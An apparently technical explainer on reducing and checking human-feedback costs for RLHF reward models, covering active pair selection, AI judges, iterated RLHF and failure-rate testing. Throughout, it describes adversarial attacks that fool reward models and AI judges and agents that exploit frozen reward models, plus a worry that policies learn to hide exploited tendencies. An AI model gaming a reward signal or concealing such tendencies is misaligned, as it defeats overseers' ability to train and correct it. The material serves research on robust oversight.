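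Labelling only the most informative comparisons can reduce the cost of human feedback. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label provides about the reward model's parameters grows with P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability that the first response wins, and with the square of the difference between the two responses' features. A label therefore provides little information when the responses are almost identical, because their features barely differ, or when their rewards are very different, because the winner is almost certain. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) selects pairs with a moderate difference in reward, spread over many kinds of response.

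This criterion is a good guide to what a reward model has not yet learned, but it is poor at finding adversarial examples that the model confidently misjudges, because it relies on the model's own predictions. In the earlier example of a bad response scored 3 points above a good one, P(1 − P) is only 0.045, compared with 0.25 for an even match. The pair therefore ranks as uninformative, although its label would reveal a large error.

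Dwaracherla and colleagues compared several methods for choosing which two responses a simulated annotator should compare. For each prompt, the methods chose from 100 responses generated by a small language model. The researchers also trained ten small networks to predict reward, and differences among their predictions indicated where the data left the reward uncertain. One method, infomax, picked the two responses for which the networks' predictions of the winner varied most. Another, double Thompson sampling, drew one network at random and picked the response it scored highest, then drew more networks until one scored a different response highest, and picked that response too.

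Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it also used labels on responses that were already clearly poor. Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about 3,000 comparisons to reach the quality that random selection reached with 30,000. Quality means how often the simulated annotator preferred the highest-scoring of 100 responses to an ordinary one.

Double Thompson sampling can also catch errors that all ten networks share, which matters for adversarial training. If every network overrates the same response, infomax measures no disagreement and never selects that response for labelling. Double Thompson sampling picks it as the favourite, finds no rival after 30 tries, and compares it with a response chosen at random, so the annotator can expose the error. However, the method chooses only among 100 responses written by the starting model, which corresponds to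 about 3.6 nats of optimisation, so it will rarely encounter the stranger responses that a trained attacker or a policy produces.

Google DeepMind researchers later repeated the idea at a larger scale in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on up to 200,000 prompts, using a reward model with 100 small networks attached to measure uncertainty. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the method selected the pair whose comparison had the most uncertain result. For a question about whether a remark was positive or negative, for example, it passed over the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and chose two responses that gave different answers. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy did as well as one trained conventionally on 200,000.

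Pair selection accounts for only part of this gain. The new method also updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons, whereas the conventional one collected all its data from the starting policy. These updates produced a large improvement even when the researchers chose pairs at random.

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons collected their way would match a billion collected conventionally. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n comparisons,

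w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b),

with separate values of a and b for each. If both the measured gain and the projected one lie on these curves, the number of conventional comparisons needed to keep up grows roughly as the 2.2th power of the number collected by the new method. The projection extends the conventional curve 5,000 times beyond the largest dataset in the experiment, so the thousandfold saving is a conjecture, while the tenfold saving is a measurement.

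The measured savings come from experiments with simulated annotators. In both DeepMind studies, a larger reward model supplied the labels and also judged the results. *ActiveDPO* (2025), another study of selection, did the same because paying people to label new responses at every step would have cost too much. People may take longer to label pairs chosen for their uncertainty and disagree about them more, whereas a simulated annotator takes no longer over a difficult pair than an easy one. None of these experiments measured resistance to attack. They make it plausible that a developer could get the same average quality by buying a tenth as many ordinary comparisons, but give little indication of how many confirmed failures it would take to fix the reward model's worst errors.

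### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

A developer can also have a language model label everything and pay people to correct the labels most likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way of finding those labels. They train a reward model on the language model's labels, then score every pair again and calculate

Δ = r(response labelled better) − r(response labelled worse).

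A large positive Δ means the label fits the general pattern the reward model has learned. A Δ near or below zero means the label fits badly, and comparisons with human labels confirmed that such labels were wrong more often. The researchers rank the pairs by Δ and split them into groups where the curve bends sharply. They keep the labels with the highest Δ, reverse those with the most negative Δ without human review, and send the pairs just above those to people. Then they retrain the reward model and repeat.

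On two public datasets, one of assistant conversations and one of summaries, this method matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Policies trained on the resulting data did better than those trained only on human labels.

The method works well when the language model's mistakes are scattered, because they conflict with the pattern in the other labels, but consistent mistakes become part of that pattern. Suppose that the language model always rates confident responses higher, and that an attacker has produced 1,000 confident but false answers. The reward model would learn this bias from the labels, the false answers would get a large positive Δ, and no person would see them. Xu and colleagues do have people check some of the pairs with the highest Δ, but this sample is less than 0.1% of the data and is only meant to catch a serious misunderstanding of the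 task. A larger sample of the apparently safe labels is worth the expense for adversarial examples, because many failures may exploit one weakness.

Liu and colleagues divided the work differently. In each of eight rounds, they tested the current reward model on comparisons that people had checked and noted where it was wrong or unsure. They retrieved up to eight similar comparisons from a pool of unchecked data for each error, and fewer when the reward model was right but not confident. Several language models then labelled the retrieved comparisons, guided by similar examples that people had already labelled. Each human judgement thus helped select several other comparisons to label where the reward model was known to be weak. About a million comparisons went through this stage. The remaining tens of millions had no human review.

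The human labels contributed most of the improvement in the first round, the only round in which the researchers measured each contribution separately. Filtering the new data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3, and using the human labels as examples for the language models added another 0.9. The researchers also relabelled their human-checked comparisons in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

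| Who labelled | Questions with an objective answer | Matters of taste |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

If unaided annotators made independent errors, a majority of three would match the original labels on about 91% of objective questions, and a majority of five on about 95%. The best combination is therefore equivalent to about four unaided labels. This comparison somewhat overstates the combination's accuracy, because the original labels came from people who had used the same kinds of tools, and the examples came from the same collection. The annotators also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs, which are easier than most adversarial candidates.

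A reward model trained on a large dataset made this way is still open to attack. In the final stage, Liu and colleagues automatically kept any pair whose existing label agreed with their best reward model, so any error shared by both would have entered the training data. Their project produced the public reward models trained on 26 million comparisons, which failed against simple edits in the attacks described earlier.

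### Whether AI judges remove the cost

If an AI judge could confirm failures as reliably as a person, the cost of human feedback in this step would almost disappear. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks provide a direct test, because both people and two language models judged the results. The table shows how often each confirmed that an attack had produced a real failure. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same.

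| Reward model attacked | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | Synonyms | 20% | 56% | 2% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| | Synonyms | 13% | 27% | 1% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| | Synonyms | 18% | 38% | 2% |

On two of the three reward models, both judges confirmed Adv-RM's attacks at close to the human rate. On the third, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks, while people confirmed 83%. That reward model is built on a Llama model, so the judge may share some of its weaknesses, though the experiment can't show this. The judge's verdicts may also have depended on the order of the responses, which the scoring rule would have counted as a failed attack. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial examples may fool AI judges too, which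 could lead to serious underestimates of how often the attacks succeed.

DeepSeek-R1 often made the opposite mistake, confirming failures that were false. It confirmed 56% of the synonym attacks on the Skywork model, while people confirmed 20%. If both rates held for the same attacks, at least 64% of the failures it confirmed would have been false.

A judge that wrongly confirms candidates leaves the developer training on bad pairs. If it wrongly rejects real failures, the developer needs more candidates. At an apparent hit rate of 24% instead of 83%, 1,000 confirmed failures require about 4,200 candidates instead of 1,200. More seriously, the rejected failures are probably the ones that fool the judge. They never enter the training data, and the low hit rate makes the reward model look more robust than it is.

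Both judges are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones would probably recognise gibberish in the middle of a long answer more often. But attackers and policies are improving too, and a stronger judge may still share errors with a reward model trained on similar text or on the judge's labels. AI labels also cost money, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the newest reasoning models over all their data.

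A more promising use of AI may be to make each human judgement easier. Asghari and colleagues suggest having a person check an AI's written argument for why one response is better, instead of comparing two long responses unaided. Skywork's annotators did something similar on objective questions, reading each response after a language model had marked it correct or incorrect. This sped up the work considerably, but it also gave the annotators a reason to accept the model's verdict, so their own verdicts were no longer independent of it.

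### How much human review would expose a bad judge

A developer can check an AI judge by having people review a random sample of the candidates. Ten candidates are enough to detect a gap as large as that between 24% and 83%. People would confirm six or more of the ten less than 2% of the time if the true rate were the judge's overall 24%, but about 98% of the time if it were 83%. For a pool of 1,000 candidates, reviewing ten is 1% of the work of a full review.

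Smaller gaps require larger samples. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 71% and 83%, as with DeepSeek-R1 on the same reward model, reviewers must label about 100 candidates at the usual 5% significance level. For a gap of five percentage points, they must label about 500. The sample needed depends very little on the size of the pool, so these samples are 10% and 50% of a pool of 1,000, but only 1% and 5% of a pool of 10,000. AI judges therefore save the most human labelling when there are many candidates. These estimates hold only if the human verdicts are accurate. Reviewers' errors make the gap look smaller, so each sampled candidate should get several labels or one careful expert check.

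The sample has to include candidates that the judge rejected, since all the failures missed in the Llama case were among them. The developer should also compare verdicts on each candidate instead of overall rates. Llama 405B confirmed 82% of the attacks on the largest reward model and people confirmed 79%, but similar rates don't show that they agreed on individual attacks. Two judges who each confirmed 80% of candidates at random would agree 68% of the time.

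Rare blind spots are the hardest to find by random sampling. If one kind of failure fools the judge and makes up 2% of the candidates, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of missing it, and the developer needs to sample about 150 for a 95% chance of including at least one example. The developer would find it sooner by grouping similar candidates and reviewing a few from each group.

None of these samples can reveal an error that the reviewers share with the judge. If the AI judge and the crowdworkers both accept a false claim in a medical answer, their verdicts match, and even reviewing every candidate would not reveal the error. A few labels from a doctor would be a better use of the money, even if each cost many times more.

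## Retraining, and collecting feedback as the policy changes

Once annotators have confirmed a batch of failures, the developer trains a new reward model on data that include them. Training can start from the original language model and go through all the data again, or continue from the previous reward model. Either option takes computing time but no extra human work, though the choice affects how much each label improves the reward model.

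Researchers commonly restart the reward model's training when they add new data, which gives every comparison, old or new, the same number of passes. Bukharin and colleagues did this after every attack. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did it with successive batches of comparisons for an early chat assistant at Anthropic. Retraining takes a small share of the computing in a round, about a seventh for Adv-RM.

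Continuing to train the existing reward model suits projects that update it very often. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) updated theirs 500 times in each run. After every 100,000 steps of play, they added new comparisons to a store, then trained the existing model on 6,250 batches of 16 comparisons drawn at random from it. This gives old labels far more influence than new ones, even though the newest labels are the ones that concern the policy's current behaviour. On their fullest schedule, a label from the first batch would be used roughly 20,000 times by the end of the run, and one from the last batch about 23 times. A developer could draw the newest labels more often, at the risk of overfitting to them. None of these projects compared the two starting points directly, so there is little evidence that either needs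 fewer labels.

### How much adversarial data to include

There is no established rule for the proportion of adversarial to ordinary comparisons. About 6% of Redwood's labelled data were adversarial, with no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary data. Dinan and colleagues' classifier did lose some accuracy on ordinary data, and adding more than about 1,000 of Adv-RM's pairs per round was harmful.

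A thousand pairs containing attacks can have a large effect even in a dataset of 50,000. In a reward model that has finished training, the gradients from ordinary comparisons roughly cancel out, while attacks that exploit the same weakness all have large gradients and push the parameters in a similar direction. The model may then learn a cruder rule than the developer intended. If every attack is a long text with gibberish in the middle, the model can fit the corrections as well by giving all long texts a low score as by recognising gibberish. To rule this out, the better response in each pair should resemble the attack in everything except the fault, which in this example includes being of similar length.

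Bai and colleagues collected 44,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses, and 42,000 in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. Reward models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other. A mixture worked better, but many of the early policies trained on it gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure.

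The researchers blamed the way they had collected the data. A flat refusal is easy to learn and is enough for a high harmlessness score. Because crowdworkers always continued the conversation from the worse response, the data contained few examples of an excellent answer to a harmful request, such as one that explains why the request is harmful. Using more helpfulness prompts in policy training partly solved the problem, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions of the two kinds of data. The same problem arises in adversarial training when a confirmed failure is paired with a slightly less bad response, because the reward model gets an example of what to avoid but no example of a good response. Writing or finding a good response is extra work that a count of labels doesn't include.

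### Policies that exploit a frozen reward model

A reward model's training data describe how earlier policies behaved, and the next policy will behave differently, however well a developer retrains the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this problem with simulated robots and Atari games. Annotators compared video clips one or two seconds long, normally throughout training. In one test, the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start. The number of labels stayed the same, at 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game, and a program with access to the true score supplied them.

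Agents did poorly when the reward model learned only from early clips, which showed only part of what mattered in the game. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley could go on indefinitely. Collecting the same number of labels throughout training fixed this.

Ibarz and colleagues tested frozen reward models trained on much more feedback. For each of nine games, they took the reward model from their most successful run, which had learned from 6,800 comparisons collected during play, and trained a new agent against it for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although a reward model that is accurate from the first step should make learning easier. In three games it did much worse, because it found loopholes that raised its predicted reward while its game score collapsed.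 Leike and colleagues reproduce this Atari experiment. When labelling continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary lapses of this kind, especially with noisy labels, but no lasting ones.

The frozen reward model worked well for training its first agent but failed with a second, whose training took a different course and reached situations the first had not. A developer who has corrected a reward model against one policy therefore can't assume it is safe to use with another, even one of the same size and design.

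Keeping the reward model up to date took little feedback. Ibarz and colleagues reduced labelling during training from about 53 comparisons per 100,000 steps to about 5, and the labelled clips covered less than 1% of play. But they chose the clips at random, and a small random sample is likely to miss rare exploits. Five comparisons contain ten clips, so the chance that at least one clip shows an exploit is about 65% if the exploit takes up 10% of play, and about 10% if it takes up 1%. An exploit that rare hardly affects the score in an Atari game, but it is more serious when a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of its answers.

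A program also supplied most of these labels, and it responded immediately. In the runs with human annotators, people labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent played another 1.2 million steps in between. Those runs did clearly worse in three games, which the researchers attribute to mistakes and to annotators' own ideas of good play rather than to the delay. Labels were also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 cost $36, for five hours' work at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Judging a two-second clip takes a few seconds, whereas checking a long chatbot answer can take many minutes.

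### Fresh comparisons every week

Bai and colleagues applied the same idea to a language model with 52 billion parameters. Their reward models were less reliable at high scores, and they suspected that the data contained too few high-scoring responses. They therefore had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They repeated this about once a week for five weeks. This produced 22,000 comparisons, roughly 4,400 a week, in addition to 96,000 earlier comparisons for helpfulness.

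The researchers trained two policies with identical settings and equally large datasets to test whether the fresh data helped for reasons other than its quantity. One dataset had about 44,000 comparisons between responses from the starting model. The other had about 15,000 of those, 15,000 between responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and 15,000 from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Some of its advantage may come from the annotators, who probably improved over the project, and some from the best-of-several comparisons, which did not require weekly updates. Even so, the newer comparisons were more useful than the older ones they replaced.

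The newer comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of held-out comparisons from the starting model, 70% of those from the middle group and 67% of those from the weekly rounds. As policies improve, the two responses in a pair tend to be closer in quality, so a single label becomes weaker evidence. Weekly updates did not eliminate overoptimisation. The policies improved a great deal in training, but crowdworkers' ratings of them did not match the reward models' predictions. Reinforcement learning also reduces the variety of responses that annotators see. The researchers partly made up for this by collecting comparisons on several versions of the policy at once.

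Meta's Llama 2 project also collected feedback repeatedly, according to *RLHF Workflow* (2024). The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure "naturally expensive and time-consuming". Bai and colleagues' experiment used equal-sized datasets, which suggests that the expense need not come from additional labels. A developer can spread a fixed number of comparisons over several rounds, but then has to keep annotators available for weeks and wait for their work before each new round of training. Feedback costs more when people must interact with the system before there is anything to judge. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds on one task, building a tower in a virtual world, and the first took 55,000 episodes.

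### What changed over four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this process round by round in a controlled experiment, using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human annotators. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled one pair of the latest policy's responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model, starting from the same base model each time, and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

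After the first round, gold scores fell below zero for policies that moved more than about 200 nats of KL from the initial policy. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the initial policy each time kept positive gold scores even at that distance, and the reward model's scores were closer to the gold scores. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every variant. These KL figures are for reinforcement learning and are not comparable with those for best-of-n sampling.

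Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Training on only the newest 1,000, or on a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, did worse but still much better than stopping after one round. All three approaches used the same 4,000 labels, so discarding old comparisons reduced computation but not human work. That saving is of little use when labels are the main expense. With only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the reward model in the fourth round had no more data than the one in the first, so its advantage came from the data being about a more recent policy.

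Wolf and colleagues also tried to carry over what earlier reward models had learned by averaging their scores or their parameters. With the 70-million-parameter models, this was hardly better than using the latest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one did nearly as well as pooling all the data.

The policy's starting point in each round mattered as much as the data. Results were most reliable when each round began from the initial policy. When a round began from the previous round's policy, any damage carried over. Those policies overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new parameters gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. A better reward model does not always repair a policy that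 an earlier one has damaged, partly because such a policy produces too narrow a range of responses to recover.

The averages don't show one remaining weakness. In every round, the gap between the reward model's full distribution of scores and the gold model's narrowed at first, then widened again as the policy moved further. The early rounds may also help less in practice than they did in this experiment. The first round had only 1,000 comparisons, half of what Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. A developer who starts with 50,000 comparisons has less room for easy improvement.

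### How many corrections a moving policy needs

AI safety researchers debated in 2023 whether this process can keep up with a capable policy. Sceptics argued that feedback might eventually make the reward model accurate, but that the number of labels needed could grow linearly or exponentially, depending on how corrections generalise. If people have to correct most adversarial examples individually, the reward model saves almost no human effort, and developers might as well train the policy directly on human judgements. Explicit adversarial training had left every kind of model open to attack, and the sceptics saw no reason why the implicit version in repeated RLHF should do better. They also expected policies to exploit errors before people could supply enough corrections, especially when teaching a policy abilities that no human has, because that would take many more training steps.

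The other side replied that a reward model only has to be right, on average, about what the current policy writes, not about every input. Each batch of feedback allows a little more optimisation, and people then label the new responses. A less robust reward model therefore needs more labels, but the number needed had been falling as models grew. RLHF was already a commercial success, and this side expected companies to notice and fix reward hacking early because it makes products worse.

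Both sides accepted that the end product is the policy, so a reward model with errors that no policy ever exploited would do no harm. Collecting labels as the policy changes could make the errors it does exploit much easier to find. Suppose a policy moves 10 nats in five rounds of 2 nats. The full move concentrates it on 1 in 22,000 of its original responses, and each round concentrates it on about one in seven of its current responses. An annotator who reads 100 random responses in each round will then see about 14 of the kind the policy is about to favour. Finding 14 of the final kind among the starting policy's responses would mean reading about 300,000. The exponential growth in Aouad and colleagues' law applies to comparisons chosen in advance, and labelling in small steps avoids it, provided each step is small enough that the next errors already appear in the responses being labelled.

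The number of labels needed depends on how far each correction generalises. Suppose there are 20 superficial features, such as flattery or invented references, and the reward model overrates any bad response with at least one of them. There are 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, possible combinations. Suppose also that each candidate needs three labels and 80% of candidates yield a correction. If each correction fixes only one combination, covering them all takes over a million corrections, or about 3.9 million labels. If 50 corrections are enough to teach the reward model to disregard a feature wherever it appears, the total is 1,000 corrections, or 3,750 labels. A 21st feature would double the number of labels in the first case and add fewer than 200 in the second.

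Now suppose that the policy stays close to its starting point and combines only a few of these features at a time.

| Most features combined in one response | Possible failures | Labels if each correction fixes one failure | Labels if 50 corrections fix a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,350 | about 5,100 | 3,750 |
| 5 | 21,699 | about 81,000 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 616,665 | about 2.3 million | 3,750 |
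| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 3.9 million | 3,750 |

Which side is right about generalisation hardly matters for a policy that combines at most three features, but it becomes important when optimisation is strong enough to produce unusual combinations. The toy model leaves out the difficulty of finding the failures and assumes a fixed list of features, whereas a more capable policy may discover new ones.

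Later results support the second side on the value of frequent feedback. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the newest 1,000 comparisons produced a better reward model than the first 1,000. Asghari and colleagues needed a tenth as many comparisons, partly because of frequent updates. Simulated annotators supplied the labels in both experiments. The evidence on model size is less consistent. Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation in Bai and colleagues' study and gave better results in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but inserted sentences fooled larger public reward models more often.

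Corrections seem to carry over well within a kind of failure but badly between kinds. Two rounds of Adv-RM were enough to stop that attack, which would hardly be possible if every failure needed its own correction. But training against one kind of edit often gave little protection against another, and training on failures from two earlier rounds did not improve Nie and colleagues' older model on the third round's questions. If this pattern holds, the number of labels needed depends mainly on how many kinds of failure a policy will find, which none of these experiments was designed to count.

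Whether a policy changes faster than annotators can label its outputs depends on how developers organise the work. In Bai and colleagues' procedure and in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a policy trains for a limited time against a fixed reward model, and the developer can stop it early and wait for labels, so slow annotation delays training. Twenty week-long rounds take almost five months, and a company in a hurry may prefer fewer rounds with more optimisation in each. Wolf and colleagues' failed runs illustrate the danger, since a single round of excessive optimisation can damage a policy that the developer then continues to train.

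### Measuring the robustness tax

One participant in the 2023 debate worried less about the labels than about what a policy learns while exploiting an error. He thought that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might strengthen a tendency, and that later training might teach the policy to hide this tendency instead of removing it. His opponent considered exploiting a reward model mostly harmless and saw no safety issue beyond the need for more labels.

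The debate produced a proposal for measuring the cost of avoiding the problem. The developer saves a copy of the policy, trains it for a while against the current reward model, and has people judge the responses. If they find reward hacking, the developer retrains the reward model on their judgements, discards the new policy and returns to the saved copy. Training continues from the new policy only if people approve of its responses, so the final policy includes no training steps that people found to have rewarded the wrong thing. Comparing the number of labels this takes with the number ordinary repeated RLHF needs to produce an equally good policy gives an estimate of the "robustness tax", the extra cost of working with a reward model that policies can exploit.

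Suppose training has ten stages and judging one attempt takes 300 labels. If people approve every first attempt, the total is 3,000 labels. If each stage needs four attempts, the total is 12,000, which is four times as many as ordinary RLHF needs if it reaches the same quality with 3,000. The ratio would also be evidence of how well corrections generalise. If one correction fixes a whole family of failures, the second attempt should usually pass, but if it fixes only a single failure, the retrained policy will find a similar one and the number of attempts will grow.

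Wolf and colleagues' comparison of starting points is a partial test. When each reward model learned from a fixed-size sample of all the data, policies that restarted from the beginning improved every round, while those that continued from the last policy got stuck. Both used the same number of labels, so restarting did not increase the need for feedback here. It wasted the computing spent on earlier policies and limited how far any policy could progress, since each had only 6,000 steps. But the researchers always returned to the start and moved on after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the gold model's scores had fallen. In the proposed procedure, people have to approve each stage, and the labels they need to decide may make up most of the tax.

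## Checking whether the target has been met

A reward model usually does well on the comparisons it learned from, so a developer needs separate labels to check it. Most of these labels will only confirm that a response was fine, and a stricter target requires more labels.

### How many clean samples a target requires

Suppose that a reward model badly overrates a share p of the responses from some source. If a developer draws n responses independently, the probability that none of them is a failure is (1 − p)^n. A clean sample is evidence against any p that would have made it unlikely, and the usual threshold is 5%. Setting

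(1 − p)^n = 0.05

gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. If n independent samples contain no failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three.

| Target failure rate | Clean samples needed | Labels, at three per sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 900 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 9,000 |
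| 0.001% | 300,000 | 900,000 |

At two minutes per label, the last row would take 30,000 hours.

These figures are minimums, because a single failure in the sample raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A reward model that fails half as often as the target allows would have no failures in the sample only 22% of the time, and one that fails a tenth as often would have none 74% of the time. The developer therefore needs either a reward model much better than the target or a sample large enough to show that the target is met despite a few failures.

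The samples also have to be independent. Thirty responses to each of 100 prompts make 3,000 responses, but if failures cluster by prompt, they may give little more information than 100 independent samples.

Reviewers can miss failures or wrongly flag good responses. If they miss a quarter of the failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 4/n. False alarms are more common. A majority vote of three reviewers who are each right 75% of the time would wrongly flag about 47 of 300 good responses. If each reviewer is right 95% of the time, the vote would still wrongly flag about 2,200 of 300,000. Someone more reliable has to re-examine everything the first reviewers flag.

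### What a clean sample covers

The rule of three applies only to the source that the developer sampled. Policy training changes that source, and it favours exactly the responses that the reward model overrates. Raising the probability of a group of responses from q to s requires a KL divergence of at least

s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q)).

A developer who finds no failures in 3,000 responses from the starting policy knows that its failure rate, q, is probably below 0.1%. But if q is 0.1%, a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.37 nats from the starting policy could fail 10% of the time. Even if the developer finds no failures in 300,000 responses, a divergence of 0.83 nats could be enough to reach 10%.

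That is the worst case, in which training does nothing but favour the failures. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a simplified policy that answers a single prompt, wrong rewards barely affect training if they go to sufficiently improbable responses. However, their proof guarantees this only below a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A clean sample from the starting policy is therefore better evidence about a short training run than about a long one.

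The developer has to repeat the test whenever the policy changes substantially. With a 1% target and three labels per sample, testing after each of 20 rounds takes 18,000 labels. Repeated testing also gives a bad reward model more chances to pass. If its failure rate stays at 1%, each test has a 5% chance of finding no failures, and the chance that at least one of the 20 tests finds none is 64%. Keeping that overall chance at 5% takes about 6/p samples per test, which doubles the total to 36,000 labels.

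### Directing the search towards likely failures

Reviewing the situations most likely to go wrong can reduce the number of samples needed. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tried this on simulated cars and humanoid robots. Their median humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the humanoid's training used.

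The researchers trained a small network to predict the probability that the agent would fail from a given starting situation. The finished agent failed too rarely to supply examples, so the network learned from records of earlier, weaker versions. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 starting situations for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median search took 5 episodes for the car and 33 for the humanoid. Random testing took 198 times as many episodes for the car and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid.

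A failure found this way doesn't show how common failures are. To estimate the rate, the researchers drew ordinary situations, kept each with probability √f(x), ran the agent on those they kept, and calculated

estimated failure rate = Z × average of c(x)/√f(x),

where c(x) is 1 if the agent failed and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of √f over ordinary situations. Dividing by √f corrects for having tested risky situations more often.

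Suppose that f is 0.25 for 1% of responses and 0.0001 for the rest, so Z is about 0.015. The risky 1% then makes up about a third of what people review. Each failure found there counts as 0.03 of a failure, while each one found among the responses predicted to be safe counts as 1.5. The method therefore gives accurate results quickly if the predictor is good, but a single failure among the responses predicted to be safe can change the estimate greatly.

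To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate of the rate has to cover every kind of failure.

The method assumes that weaker versions of a model fail in ways related to the final version's failures. For a reward model, the weaker versions would be those from earlier rounds, and the developer already has their confirmed failures. Evidence for the assumption is mixed. Redwood's earlier classifiers also missed most of the rewrites that the final one missed, but in Nie and colleagues' experiment, training an older model on two rounds of failures did not help it with the third. If the predictor gives a new kind of failure a very low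 probability, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the directed one, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A clean sample may also contain responses that came close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such near misses to predict failures in much larger samples. For each query, they measured the probability p that a language model's answer would show some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They converted each p into a score,

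ψ = −log(−log p),

and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in a larger sample.

For example, suppose that 1 query in 100 has a p of at least 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%. Then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a p of about 5%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

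Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

The forecast assumes that the highest scores follow this straight line (a Gumbel tail, in statistical terms) and that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The second assumption is a serious restriction for reward models, because training a policy changes the distribution by design. The researchers did not study such changes, and they tested language models, not reward models.

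Applying the method to a reward model could also require many labels. Measuring p by having people judge 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts would take 100,000 labels. Using 1,000 pairs that people have already judged would take no new labels. For each pair, p would be the probability that the reward model assigns to the wrong answer, σ(r(worse) − r(better)). However, the forecast would cover only pairs of the same kind.

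### What benchmark scores predict

Developers can use public benchmarks without collecting labels, since the benchmarks' makers have already supplied them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

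Malik and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark scores predicted results in use. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of responses chosen by best-of-16 sampling. But best-of-16 is light optimisation, at most about 1.8 nats. They also used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models did badly when the policy was built on a different base model. They conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient. They reported the best checkpoint of each policy, so their results don't show whether it later got worse.

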